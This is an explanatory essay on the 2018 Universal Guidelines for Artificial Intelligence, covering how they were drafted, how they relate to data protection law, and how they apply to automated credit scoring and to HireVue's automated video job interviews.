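# The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (2018): the twelve principles and their explanatory memorandum

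## What the Guidelines are and how the text was written

The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which some sources shorten to UGAI, are twelve short principles for the design and use of AI systems. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, announced them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. Two are rights of individuals, eight are obligations on the bodies that run AI systems, and two are prohibitions. The coalition published the principles alongside the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) (the memorandum), which gives brief reasons for them.

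The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, set up The Public Voice in 1996 to involve the public in decisions about the future of the internet, largely by bringing non-governmental organisations together with officials. The Guidelines list no authors, but Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president in 2018, helped draft them, according to TU Wien's profile *Marc Rotenberg*. Rotenberg led EPIC until 2020 and started the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in July of that year, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*. CAIDP, which Rotenberg leads with Merve Hickok, has promoted the Guidelines ever since.

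The launch took place at a Public Voice symposium on AI, ethics and fundamental rights, in the same week and city as the annual conference of the world's data protection commissioners. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018) places the symposium before the conference, while the explanatory memorandum places the announcement at the conference itself. The commissioners had their own declaration on ethics and data protection in AI, which bears the same date as the Guidelines. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) records that Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the Guidelines on the day of the launch.

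In paraphrase, the twelve principles are these:

1. Right to Transparency: people can find out why an AI system decided their case as it did.
2. Right to Human Determination: a person makes the final decision.
3. Identification Obligation: the public can learn which institution is responsible for a system.
4. Fairness Obligation: institutions keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of their systems.
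5. Assessment and Accountability Obligation: institutions weigh a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and answer for its decisions.
6. Accuracy, Reliability, and Validity Obligations: institutions make sure that decisions have all three qualities.
7. Data Quality Obligation: institutions know where their data came from and check that it is good and relevant.
8. Public Safety Obligation: institutions assess the dangers of systems that control physical devices, and add safety controls.
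9. Cybersecurity Obligation: institutions protect their systems against attack.
10. Prohibition on Secret Profiling: no institution may run a secret profiling system.
11. Prohibition on Unitary Scoring: no national government may give its citizens or residents a general-purpose score.
12. Termination Obligation: an institution must shut down a system that humans can no longer control.

### The debt to data protection law

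The idea of giving individuals rights and institutions duties is much older than the debate about AI. The explanatory memorandum traces it to fair information practices, the rules that data protection specialists developed for organisations that keep records on people. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wrote the best-known early version in 1973. It allowed people to find out what a file on them contained and have mistakes corrected, required record-keepers to make sure the data were reliable, and prohibited record systems whose existence was secret.

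Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers the files of US federal agencies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, recommended a similar scheme to its members in its Privacy Guidelines of 1980. The Council of Europe followed with Convention 108, the first binding treaty on data protection. States began signing it on 28 January 1981, a date the Public Voice marks as International Privacy Day.

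The memorandum's reference list includes all three instruments and the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009. Kanteron Systems' *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a notice from a Spanish company that signed the Guidelines, describes the declaration as reaffirming the international privacy instruments and calling for concrete action on new challenges. The declaration may have mattered more than its place in an alphabetical list suggests. On 17 October 2018, CSISAC, which represents civil society at the OECD, invited its members to sign the Guidelines. Its invitation, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes the declaration as the main reference document for the undertaking.

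The drafters shifted the focus of the rules from records, which the older instruments mainly cover, to decisions. A right of access lets someone read the file that a lender holds. Principle 1 also covers how the lender's system used that file to reach a refusal. None of the twelve principles contains the word "privacy" or requires anyone's consent, which is striking given the older instruments they draw on.

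### Scope and terms in the memorandum

The memorandum opens with a general part on what the principles cover. It limits the Guidelines to systems that affect people's rights. The one-page Guidelines do not state this limit, so someone who reads only that page would think they cover every AI system. The limit makes little difference for decisions on credit or jobs, which plainly affect rights. Its effect is less clear for a principle like the eighth, on physical devices, because a machine can endanger bystanders without deciding anything about them.

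The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence do not define "artificial intelligence". The explanatory memorandum calls the term broad and imprecise, notes that people dispute whether AI is possible, and assumes only that it involves some degree of automated decision-making. This covers both machine learning and rule-based systems, in which programmers write the criteria by hand. An institution therefore cannot escape the principles by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI. One weakness is that the memorandum does not explain when an output becomes a decision. For example, a system that writes text on request does not decide anyone's case until someone uses it for that purpose.

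"Institution" means any public or private body that develops and deploys AI systems. The drafters chose the term over the more familiar "organization" because it conveys that the obligations are permanent and ongoing. Only principle 11 applies more narrowly, to national governments.

The drafters wanted the principles included in ethical standards, national law, international agreements, and the design of systems. These differ greatly in how binding they are, and the memorandum does not specify which principles belong in which. It also names no regulator or penalty.

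### From the October draft to the final preamble

Two weeks before the launch EPIC circulated a draft marked 9 October 2018 (the October draft) with an address for comments. Its preamble is close to the final one. The changes of substance are few enough to set side by side:

| October draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| AI decisions implicate "fairness, accountability, and democracy" | "fairness, accountability, and transparency" |
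| Data analysis produces "outcomes" with real consequences | "significant outcomes" |
| The purpose is "to guide" the design and use of AI | "to inform and improve" it |
| No statement of aims | Maximise benefits, minimise risk, protect human rights |
| Responsibility lies with institutions that "develop and deploy" AI | Institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" it |

The memorandum does not explain these edits. Replacing "democracy" made the preamble consistent with the first principle but removed the text's only reference to democracy. The earlier wording was already public by then, since the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018), a notice that preceded the public sign-on, repeats it.

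Adding "fund" has the largest practical reach. It extends primary responsibility to research agencies, and on a natural reading to investors, even if they never run a system. But the memorandum's definition of an institution still covers only bodies that develop and deploy AI. A body that only funds AI therefore shares the responsibility stated in the preamble but falls outside the definition on which the numbered obligations depend.

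On 26 October 2018, three days after the launch, EPIC sent comments to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research. The NSF had asked for views on updating the federal government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research, after EPIC and several scientific societies petitioned for a chance to comment. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), Rotenberg, Lorraine Kisselburgh and Haley Hinkle argued that the Guidelines call on institutions that fund AI, "such as the NSF", to confront its ethical and legal implications. They asked the agency to adopt the principles and enforce them across funding, research and deployment.

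Those comments are the fullest early reading of the Guidelines by their sponsors. The memorandum covers the data quality principle in a single sentence, while the comments run to ten pages, go through the plan's seven strategies one at a time, and apply the principles to real systems, including a recruiting tool at Amazon and software that scores criminal defendants. The comments were also written to persuade one agency, and in places they go beyond the wording of the principles. They show how EPIC understood the Guidelines, but the other signatories had not agreed to them.

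### Endorsements and legal force

At the launch, EPIC counted more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries as signatories. They included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. By 25 October the figures had passed 200 individuals and 50 organisations, according to EPIC (2018). *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) gives figures of more than 300 experts and 70 organisations in 40 countries. It is CAIDP's complaint of 30 March 2023 to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. CAIDP reopened the Guidelines for signature that autumn, for their fifth anniversary.

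People signed through a web form, and the totals deserve some caution. The list of 2018 signatories in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) includes many of the best-known scholars of privacy and computing, but also an organisation in Fiji whose name is a string of random characters and a few individuals who appear twice.

Signing the Guidelines creates no legal duty, because they are neither a treaty nor a statute. An institution that signed them and then ignored them would at most have broken a public promise. Clarke (2019) remarked in *Principles for AI*, a sourcebook with excerpts from 22 such documents, that documents of this kind impose no actual obligations and that nobody can enforce them.

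In its complaint to the FTC, CAIDP described the Guidelines as "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act. Even if the commission agreed, the gain would be modest, because the Act lets it consider such policies as evidence that a practice is unfair but forbids it to make them the primary basis for that finding.

### How much was new

EPIC presented the Guidelines as the first human rights framework for AI. That is hard to accept because Access Now and Amnesty International had applied the rights to equality and non-discrimination to machine learning five months earlier in the Toronto Declaration, which the memorandum lists as a reference. The Guidelines' advantage over the Declaration is their broader scope.

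In the memorandum, the drafters made the more careful claim that they had combined well-established principles with new ones "not previously found in similar policy frameworks", but they did not say which were which. A later survey allows a rough test. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, including the Guidelines, and coded each passage by theme. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60, non-maleficence (which includes safety and security) in 60, and privacy in 47.

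By these figures, principles 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 were already widely shared, though the counts slightly overstate the precedent because at least ten of the documents appeared after the Guidelines. Accuracy, reliability and data quality are not among the survey's eleven ethical principles, because the researchers put such matters under technical and methodological themes, but they were not new either. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had published seven principles in January 2017 that covered data provenance and the validation of models. It had also written that institutions should be responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, which is nearly the same as the second sentence of principle 5. That included the word "institution", for which the drafters of the Guidelines gave their own reason.

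A theme count can also make a principle look newer than it is. When Jobin and colleagues listed what various documents want disclosed, they cited only the Guidelines for disclosing who is responsible for an AI system. But Clarke reprints a passage from a December 2017 document by the engineering society IEEE that calls for registers from which anyone could trace who is legally responsible for a given system. The IEEE document is also among the 84 documents surveyed. The coding was too coarse to catch the match, so a principle's absence from the survey is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it.

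That caution applies to the two prohibitions and the termination obligation, for which the survey has no theme. Clarke's excerpts reproduce actual wording, and none from before October 2018 contains a ban on government scoring or secret profiling. The ban on secret profiling was new to AI frameworks at most, because it has a clear precedent in the 1973 rule against secret record systems. The ban on unitary scoring has a better claim to being new. The drafters related it to data protection law's disfavour of universal identifiers, but those only link files, whereas a score is used to judge a person. The closest match in the survey is a March 2018 statement by a European advisory group, which Jobin and colleagues cite for the idea that dignity sets limits on automated classification.

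By contrast, human control, which the termination obligation presupposes, was already a familiar demand. A Japanese ministry had told developers to pay attention to controllability, an American industry council had promised safeguards to ensure it, and the Asilomar principles of 2017, drawn up under the Future of Life Institute, called for strict control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. Principle 12 adds an instruction for when control has already failed, which none of the passages Clarke reprints contains.

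## Credit scoring: the two rights, identification and the two prohibitions

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates how likely people are to pay their bills. The customer, called CK in the court papers, spent years trying to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision.

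The two rights, the identification obligation and the two prohibitions are the five principles relevant to a refusal like this one. The courts did not cite the Guidelines, so applying the principles to CK's case tests them but does not show how anyone has used them. The test is useful because the judges had to settle details that the drafters covered only briefly.

### What a refused customer can find out

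Principle 1 includes access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome". The drafters kept this wording after the October draft and did not define the three terms. For a credit score, the factors can naturally be read as the facts that went in, such as age or address, and the logic as how those facts raised or lowered the score. The techniques would then be the methods behind the logic, such as a points table written by hand or a model fitted to past borrowers' records.

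CK received much less than this. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic, and the company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. It lost in October 2019 but disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. The Vienna court that heard CK's next challenge saw clear signs that the information was also wrong, because it suggested very good credit standing while the actual profile had led to her being refused.

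That court asked an expert what proper disclosure would involve. The expert's answer was close to a literal reading of principle 1. It said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

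The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It added that a company must explain its calculation even when the calculation is complex.

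The Guidelines ask for less on this point. The memorandum accepts that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, and requires only that an explanation be possible. The stated aim is "independent accountability", so an explanation that only a specialist could follow might be enough. Dun & Bradstreet could then comply by sending CK a formula that meant nothing to her. This is a weakness, because someone who cannot follow the reasons for a decision cannot challenge them, which was the CJEU's main ground for requiring an intelligible account. But a specialist with the formula could catch an error that a simple summary hides, and CK had good reason to suspect one. She needed both the formula and an explanation she could understand, and the wording of principle 1 is broad enough to cover both.

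The Guidelines contain no exception for trade secrets. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Third-party review fits the idea of independent accountability well, though neither the principle nor the memorandum provides for it. EPIC read principle 1 more broadly in its 2018 comments to the NSF. It added "data" and "human agents" to the list of what people may learn, and wanted institutions to publish the results of their assessments so that outsiders could find unnoticed biases.

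### When a person has to decide

Principle 2, also unchanged from the October draft, is a single sentence that gives everyone the right to "a final determination made by a person". Read literally, it would require a member of the phone company's staff to decide every application.

The drafters withdrew most of this in the memorandum. They wrote that it is often impossible or impractical to insert a human decision before an automated one, as with an autonomous vehicle. They therefore read the principle as requiring a human assessment of the outcome when an automated system fails.

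The vehicle example justifies an exception for urgent decisions, and the drafters turned it into the general rule. A car may have to brake within a fraction of a second, before a human could decide, but an application for a phone contract can wait. The drafters also did not explain what counts as a failure or who establishes it. It is unclear, for example, whether Dun & Bradstreet's system failed if it rejected CK exactly as its designers intended. If she must prove the failure first, she depends on the explanation under principle 1, which the drafters had conceded she might be unable to follow. An "assessment" is also weaker than a "determination", since someone can assess a refusal without having the power to reverse it.

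EU law gives people less than the principle does but more than the memorandum's reading of it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, without having to show that anything failed.

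Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traced rights of this kind to a French law of 1978 and an EU directive of 1995, and found that neither had much practical effect before the GDPR. Huq could find only one German ruling on the directive's version, and the ruling held that the right did not cover credit scoring at all.

The CJEU reached the opposite result under the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the elements of the calculation and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority on 18 October 2018, five days before the launch of the Guidelines.

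If SCHUFA was right that the lender made the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either of them, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and the CJEU left it to the German court to determine whether German law contained a valid one.

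The CJEU's test would help in applying principle 2, since the memorandum leaves the term "decision" open. A bank could otherwise argue that it complies because an employee clicks the button that sends the refusal, even if the score has already settled the outcome and the employee determines nothing. The test is less helpful in intermediate cases. If a lender's staff depart from the score in one case out of five, it is unclear whether they still draw on it strongly.

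### Whether the right is worth having

Huq doubts that anyone should have a general right to a human decision and considers four possible justifications:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People might have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons.
- Machine decisions might be defective in themselves, because they lack reasoning or individual attention.
- They might do harm to society at large.

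Huq concludes that none of the four supports such a right. One of the article's examples is Flint, Michigan, which gave in to pressure from residents in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. When people made the decisions instead, they found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Huq would instead give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for due process, privacy and equality built in. In the narrow statistical sense, a credit score is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk of default do default. Huq would also not use machines for morally charged judgments or for tasks with nothing suitable to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, summarizes the conclusion as being that people should insist on better decisions, whoever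 or whatever makes them.

Huq's article deals with decisions by the state, but its argument applies quite well to credit. Lenders make many decisions and have long records of who repaid, which are the conditions under which Huq considers machine decisions feasible. If staff who judged each application themselves made more mistakes than the score does, a right to a human determination would leave more people in CK's position.

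EPIC's comments partly answer the article, although they predate it by two years. EPIC defended principle 2, arguing that it keeps humans accountable for what automated systems do and gives individuals a form of redress. Its example is incorrect information that data brokers, firms that trade in personal data, pass to one another until someone loses a job, credit or affordable health insurance. Calibration does not help that person, because a score can be right about borrowers as a group even when one borrower's file contains a stranger's debts.

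Huq's introduction includes a case of this kind from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which is on the memorandum's reference list. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

The redress argument is persuasive, but it supports only a review after the decision. EPIC seems to have accepted this, since it conceded that people cannot review automated processes at every stage and repeated the memorandum's reading. Huq thinks that claims to a human decision concern when people become involved rather than whether they do, so his position is closer to EPIC's than it first appears. His objections seriously weaken the case for principle 2 as written, but they count much less against a right to have a person review a disputed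 refusal, with the power to overturn it. The accountability argument is weaker, because principle 5 already makes institutions responsible for their AI systems' decisions, whether or not a person made them.

*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) is a more recent and more pessimistic assessment. It examines the purposes of Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has achieved none of them. The paper appeared nearly three years after SCHUFA, so a broad definition of "decision" was evidently not enough to make the right effective. Adam-Prassl wants the law to foster human agency by other means as well, because putting a human in the loop can no longer do so alone.

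### Who holds the profile

CK could at least name the company behind her score, but people whose data pass between brokers may not know whom to ask. According to the memorandum, an AI system typically holds a great deal of information about an individual, who may not even know who operates it. The memorandum gives this asymmetry as the reason for the identification obligation, and derives the prohibition on secret profiling from that obligation.

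The October draft required institutions to make the "true operator" of an AI system known to the public. The final text refers to "the institution responsible". The drafters did not explain the change. The word "true" suggests they were thinking of companies that hide behind others. But an operator may be only a contractor that runs the software with no say in its use, and the new wording better fits the preamble, which is about responsibility.

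The identification obligation works less well when several bodies are involved. A rule that the true operator be named would have identified SCHUFA, which ran the scoring. A rule that the responsible institution be named lets SCHUFA say the lender is responsible, as it did when OQ asked for her data. The sensible solution is to name both, though the principle refers to only one institution. The memorandum also requires the AI system itself to be identified, which the principle does not. This matters because a customer who does not know that software assessed her has no reason to invoke principle 1.

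The drafters also changed principle 10. The October draft prohibited "a secret profile on an individual", and the final text prohibits "a secret profiling system". The earlier version would have covered every hidden file, including the notes that a bank's fraud investigators keep on a suspect. The final version covers only systems whose existence or operator is hidden from the people they profile. But an institution now breaches the principle as soon as it sets up such a system, even if it hasn't yet profiled anyone. The principle has no exception for the police or intelligence services.

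CK's case shows what protection this change removed. Dun & Bradstreet is a known business, so the final version of principle 10 does not affect it. But if the Vienna court was right, the company showed CK a favourable profile and gave the phone operator an unfavourable one, which would have been a secret profile on an individual. The CJEU considered that CK could obtain that second profile through her ordinary right of access to her data, and that the company had to explain how it had reached the result. Under the Guidelines she would have to rely on principle 1, which applies only once there is a decision. If a known company holds a secret profile that nobody has used yet, neither principle covers it.

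### General-purpose scores

In the October draft, principle 11 was a "Prohibition on National Scoring", which barred any national government from maintaining "a score on its citizens or residents". Taken literally, this would have stopped a tax office from ranking returns by risk of error, or an education ministry from recording exam results. The drafters renamed the principle and limited it to a "general-purpose score".

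They did not discuss the edit, but their reasoning in the memorandum supports only the narrower ban. They objected to a single number that determines in advance how a person will fare in many areas of life. A score that a tax office uses only to choose which returns to check does not do this.

The drafters saw some risk that private companies would also create unitary scores. But they limited the ban to governments because market competition and regulation could conceivably keep private scores in check, while "there is not even the possibility of counterbalance" for a government's score.

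Competition does little to protect people in CK's situation. Dun & Bradstreet's customer was the phone company, not CK. Credit agencies compete to sell useful predictions to businesses, and a business has little reason to change agencies because a rejected applicant is unhappy. If several lenders buy from the same agency, an applicant faces the same score at each of them. Credit scores are much narrower than the unitary scores that worried the drafters, but they are already used for some decisions outside lending, such as the phone company's decision about CK.

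Regulation has proved more effective, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) applies if three conditions are all met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
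3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. This treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The ban covers both public and private bodies. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that public scoring can have very significant consequences because of the imbalance of power and people's dependence on public services, but that private scoring can do similar harm. For example, an insurer might set life insurance premiums using unrelated financial information from a bank, or a credit agency might use unrelated personal characteristics to decide who should get a housing loan. The Commission issued this non-binding guidance on 4 February 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines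 on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

The drafters were therefore right that regulation could restrain private scores. But EU lawmakers did this by extending to companies the kind of ban that the drafters had reserved for governments, which undermines the case for treating the two differently. Legal checks on state scoring also exist, so the claim that nothing can counterbalance a government is too strong. The European Commission cites two examples. A Dutch court found SyRI, a government risk-scoring system, unlawful in 2020, and Polish authorities abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional. Neither system produced a general-purpose score, however, and a government determined to build one might ignore its courts.

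Ordinary credit scoring remains legal under the EU AI Act. CMS's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Part I* lists, among the Commission's examples of lawful systems, scores based on a customer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act typically classifies such systems as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements on transparency, data governance and human oversight. A separate consumer credit directive bars lenders from using social network data. Authorities have been able to enforce the social scoring ban since 2 August 2025, but the Forum knew of no action under it at the time of writing.

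CK's score would be hard to place on either side of this line. The data that the Vienna court's expert wanted disclosed included her date of birth, address and sex. If the score rested mainly on those, it resembles the Commission's example of an unlawful housing loan decision more than its example of lawful credit scoring. Even for a refusal made today, that resemblance would not settle whether the scoring was unlawful, because the company might show that an address helps to predict default, or that it had not evaluated her over a period of time.

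Principle 11 also differs from the Act in that a national government would breach it just by setting up a general-purpose score, while the Act requires a link to actual or potential bad treatment. But principle 11 covers only national governments, so it would allow a municipality to score its residents' trustworthiness, counting against them such things as late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, and to withdraw benefits from those who score badly. The European Commission gives this as an example of a system the Act prohibits.

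## Automated job interviews: fairness, assessment, accuracy and data quality

HireVue, a company in Utah, sells software that lets employers interview job applicants by video with no interviewer present. In 2019 the company also offered to score the recordings automatically. Like the credit agencies that rated CK and OQ, it judged people on behalf of the businesses that would decide about them, but it relied on much less settled evidence, namely applicants' words, voices and facial movements. On 6 November 2019 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) relied partly on the Guidelines. The dispute is a good test of principles 4 to 7, which concern whether a system is fit to judge people at all.

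### How HireVue scored applicants

The employer chose the questions and the software recorded the answers. A standard 30-minute interview had about six questions but could yield up to 500,000 data points, according to a Washington Post report the Press Herald reprinted. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) lists "willingness to learn" and "personal stability" among the qualities the software estimated. Employers could use the results to decide whom to pursue, but applicants never learned their scores.

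HireVue built its models for employers from data on their top performers. According to EPIC's case page, *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score and language the rest. HireVue's chief psychologist told the Post that the face could account for 29%, with words and tone of voice making up the rest.

EPIC wrote that HireVue assessed candidates for more than 700 employers. That figure is probably too high for automated scoring, because it matches HireVue's total number of customers. The Post counted more than 100 employers that had used the AI assessments, on over a million candidates. In Kahn (2021), *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, the company's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said about 20% of customers used the predictive feature, or roughly 140 of 700.

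EPIC alleged breaches of principles 1, 4, 5 and 6. It objected under principle 1 that applicants could not see the "training data, factors, logic, or techniques" behind their assessments. That principle does not mention training data, but EPIC had already interpreted it as covering "data" in 2018.

EPIC did not cite principle 2, on human determination. If it had, HireVue could have repeated what it told WBUR's *New Technology Uses Artificial Intelligence To Screen Job Applicants* (2019) two days before the complaint, that its interviews were meant to improve the first stage of screening, not to replace human decision-making. As the SCHUFA ruling later showed for credit, that answer is weak if employers rarely look at applicants the software ranks low.

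### When bias is unfair

The October draft required institutions to ensure that AI systems "do not reflect bias", which the final text changed to "unfair bias". The Public Voice's memorandum states that all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias and discrimination. If that is true, every system would have breached the draft, so the change was necessary. A system that selects applicants has to favour some over others, and its fairness depends on whether it does so for acceptable reasons.

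The Universal Guidelines acknowledge that there is "no simple answer" to what is unfair and that it often depends on context. They state that measuring a system's outcomes is not enough and that institutions must also assess the "normative consequences", including those that existed before the system and those it may amplify.

A hypothetical example shows why outcomes are not enough. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups take an automated interview, and 60 pass in the first group but only 42 in the second. The ratio of the pass rates is 42/60, or 0.70, so applicants in the second group are 70% as likely to pass as those in the first. The employer then lowers the second group's pass mark until 60 of its members pass. The ratio is now 1, and the system no longer rejects one group more often than the other.

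But the employer still does not know whether the right people are passing. Suppose 50 applicants in each group would do the job well. The system passes 45 of them in the first group but only 30 in the second, where it often misreads accents, even with the lower pass mark. A capable applicant has a 90% chance of passing in the first group and a 60% chance in the second, despite the equal pass rates. Half of those who pass in the second group would do the job badly, compared with a quarter in the first.

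Equal pass rates can also hide unfairness to a small number of people. According to The National Law Review's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI-Based Facial Scanning Software* (2020), EPIC objected that HireVue's eye tracking could penalise visually impaired applicants, whose eyes may move differently. If one blind applicant in a group of 100 fails for that reason, the group's pass rate falls by only one percentage point.

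A gap between groups also does not prove that the system is unfair. If the job legally requires a nursing licence, and 60 people in one group hold one but only 42 in the other, an accurate system will reproduce the difference. The employer would still have to consider the gap, because the Universal Guidelines cover consequences that predate the system. They do not explain how the employer should respond. It could recruit more widely or pay for training, but it could not ignore the licence.

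HireVue defended itself mainly by citing outcomes. It told WBUR that customers had increased the diversity of their new hires by more than 55% in one year. Parker told Kahn that the company discarded datasets if using them produced different results by race, gender or age. These checks are useful but work only for traits that someone has recorded. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, acknowledged in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that it was harder to detect bias related to income or education, or the effect of a stutter.

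EPIC's evidence of bias was mostly indirect. It argued that a model built on top performers can perpetuate whatever biases shaped the existing workforce. In the passage that applies the Guidelines, it alleged that HireVue had "not established" that its assessments were free of unfair bias. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which fits the word "ensure" in principle 4. But a company can only show which biases it looked for and what it found, which doesn't prove that a system has no unfair bias of any kind.

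### Deciding whether to use the system at all

In the October draft, the accountability obligation was a single sentence that made institutions responsible for the decisions of their AI systems. A sentence later added before it says that an institution should deploy a system only after "an adequate evaluation" of its purpose, objectives, benefits and risks. No other principle gained a whole sentence. The new sentence is also the only one in the numbered duties that uses "should" instead of "must".

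Taken alone, the new sentence would let a company evaluate its system, discover serious risks and deploy it anyway. But according to the memorandum, a central purpose of the assessment is to determine whether the system should exist, and a project "should not move forward" if the assessment reveals substantial risks. The duty also continues after deployment.

This stricter rule leaves out the benefits, which the principle itself requires institutions to evaluate. Read literally, it would stop a hiring system that carried a substantial risk of bias even if the managers it replaced were more biased. In its 2018 comments to the NSF, EPIC described a softer standard, an acceptable ratio of benefits to costs and to risks that the institution has minimised and will manage. That standard is more workable, but a company can more easily claim to have met it.

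An adequate evaluation might have found that the facial analysis added little predictive power. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These figures measure something different from the facial analysis's share of the score, which could be as high as 30%. If applicants who give enthusiastic answers also look enthusiastic, facial expressions can make up much of the score while adding almost nothing to what the words already reveal. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from an association for human resources staff, Zuloaga said that people's words and faces often "align closely".

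The small number matters most for principle 5 because it shows how little an employer would lose by leaving out facial analysis. HireVue published it only after scoring more than a million candidates. An earlier evaluation might have found a greater benefit, since the company attributed the low value of visual analysis to recent advances in language-processing software. But a system's benefit can shrink over time, which is a good reason to keep assessing it after launch.

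Responsibility is harder to assign because HireVue developed the system, while employers used it and made the job offers. EPIC complained only about HireVue. Principle 5 does not cover how a developer and its customers should divide responsibility when an applicant is wrongly rejected.

### What accuracy, reliability and validity require

The Guidelines do not define the three qualities in principle 6, and the drafters added only that readers should interpret the terms "both independently and jointly". For an automated interview, they could reasonably mean the following:

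- **Accuracy:** the people whom the system rates highly do well in the job, and those it rates poorly would not have.
- **Reliability:** an applicant who gives equally good answers on another day, or with another camera, gets about the same score.
- **Validity:** the score measures what the company claims, such as emotional intelligence, and that quality matters for the job.

A system can meet one of the requirements of accuracy, reliability and validity without meeting the others. A system that gave every applicant the same score would be perfectly reliable but useless. One that rated people by the lighting in their rooms might predict performance a little, if applicants with better equipment also tended to get better reviews, but it would still not be a valid measure of dependability. If the terms are read jointly, an institution cannot make up for a failure on one with a good result on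 another.

Accuracy is the hardest to check, because an employer can compare scores with job performance only for the people it hired. A system that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant can therefore look accurate for years.

Critics mainly questioned whether the assessments were valid. Merve Hickok, now of CAIDP, told SHRM that nobody had independently and scientifically validated facial analysis as a predictor of success in a job. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, told Wired that a face does not on its own reveal emotion or character. Hickok also denied that intonation or word choice has a credible causal link to success at work, an objection that still applies when facial analysis is no longer used.

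HireVue's best answer came in April 2021, when it published an audit by Richard Landers, a professor who runs a workforce science firm (HireVue, 2021). Landers interviewed the company's scientists, reviewed close to 1,000 pages of documentation, and found that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards" for creating high-stakes assessments. The audit is decent evidence that HireVue designed its assessments carefully, but weaker evidence that any one employer's model works, because HireVue had thousands of customised models. EPIC had argued in 2018 that developers should test a system's validity in the population and setting where an institution will use it, which would mean testing each model separately.

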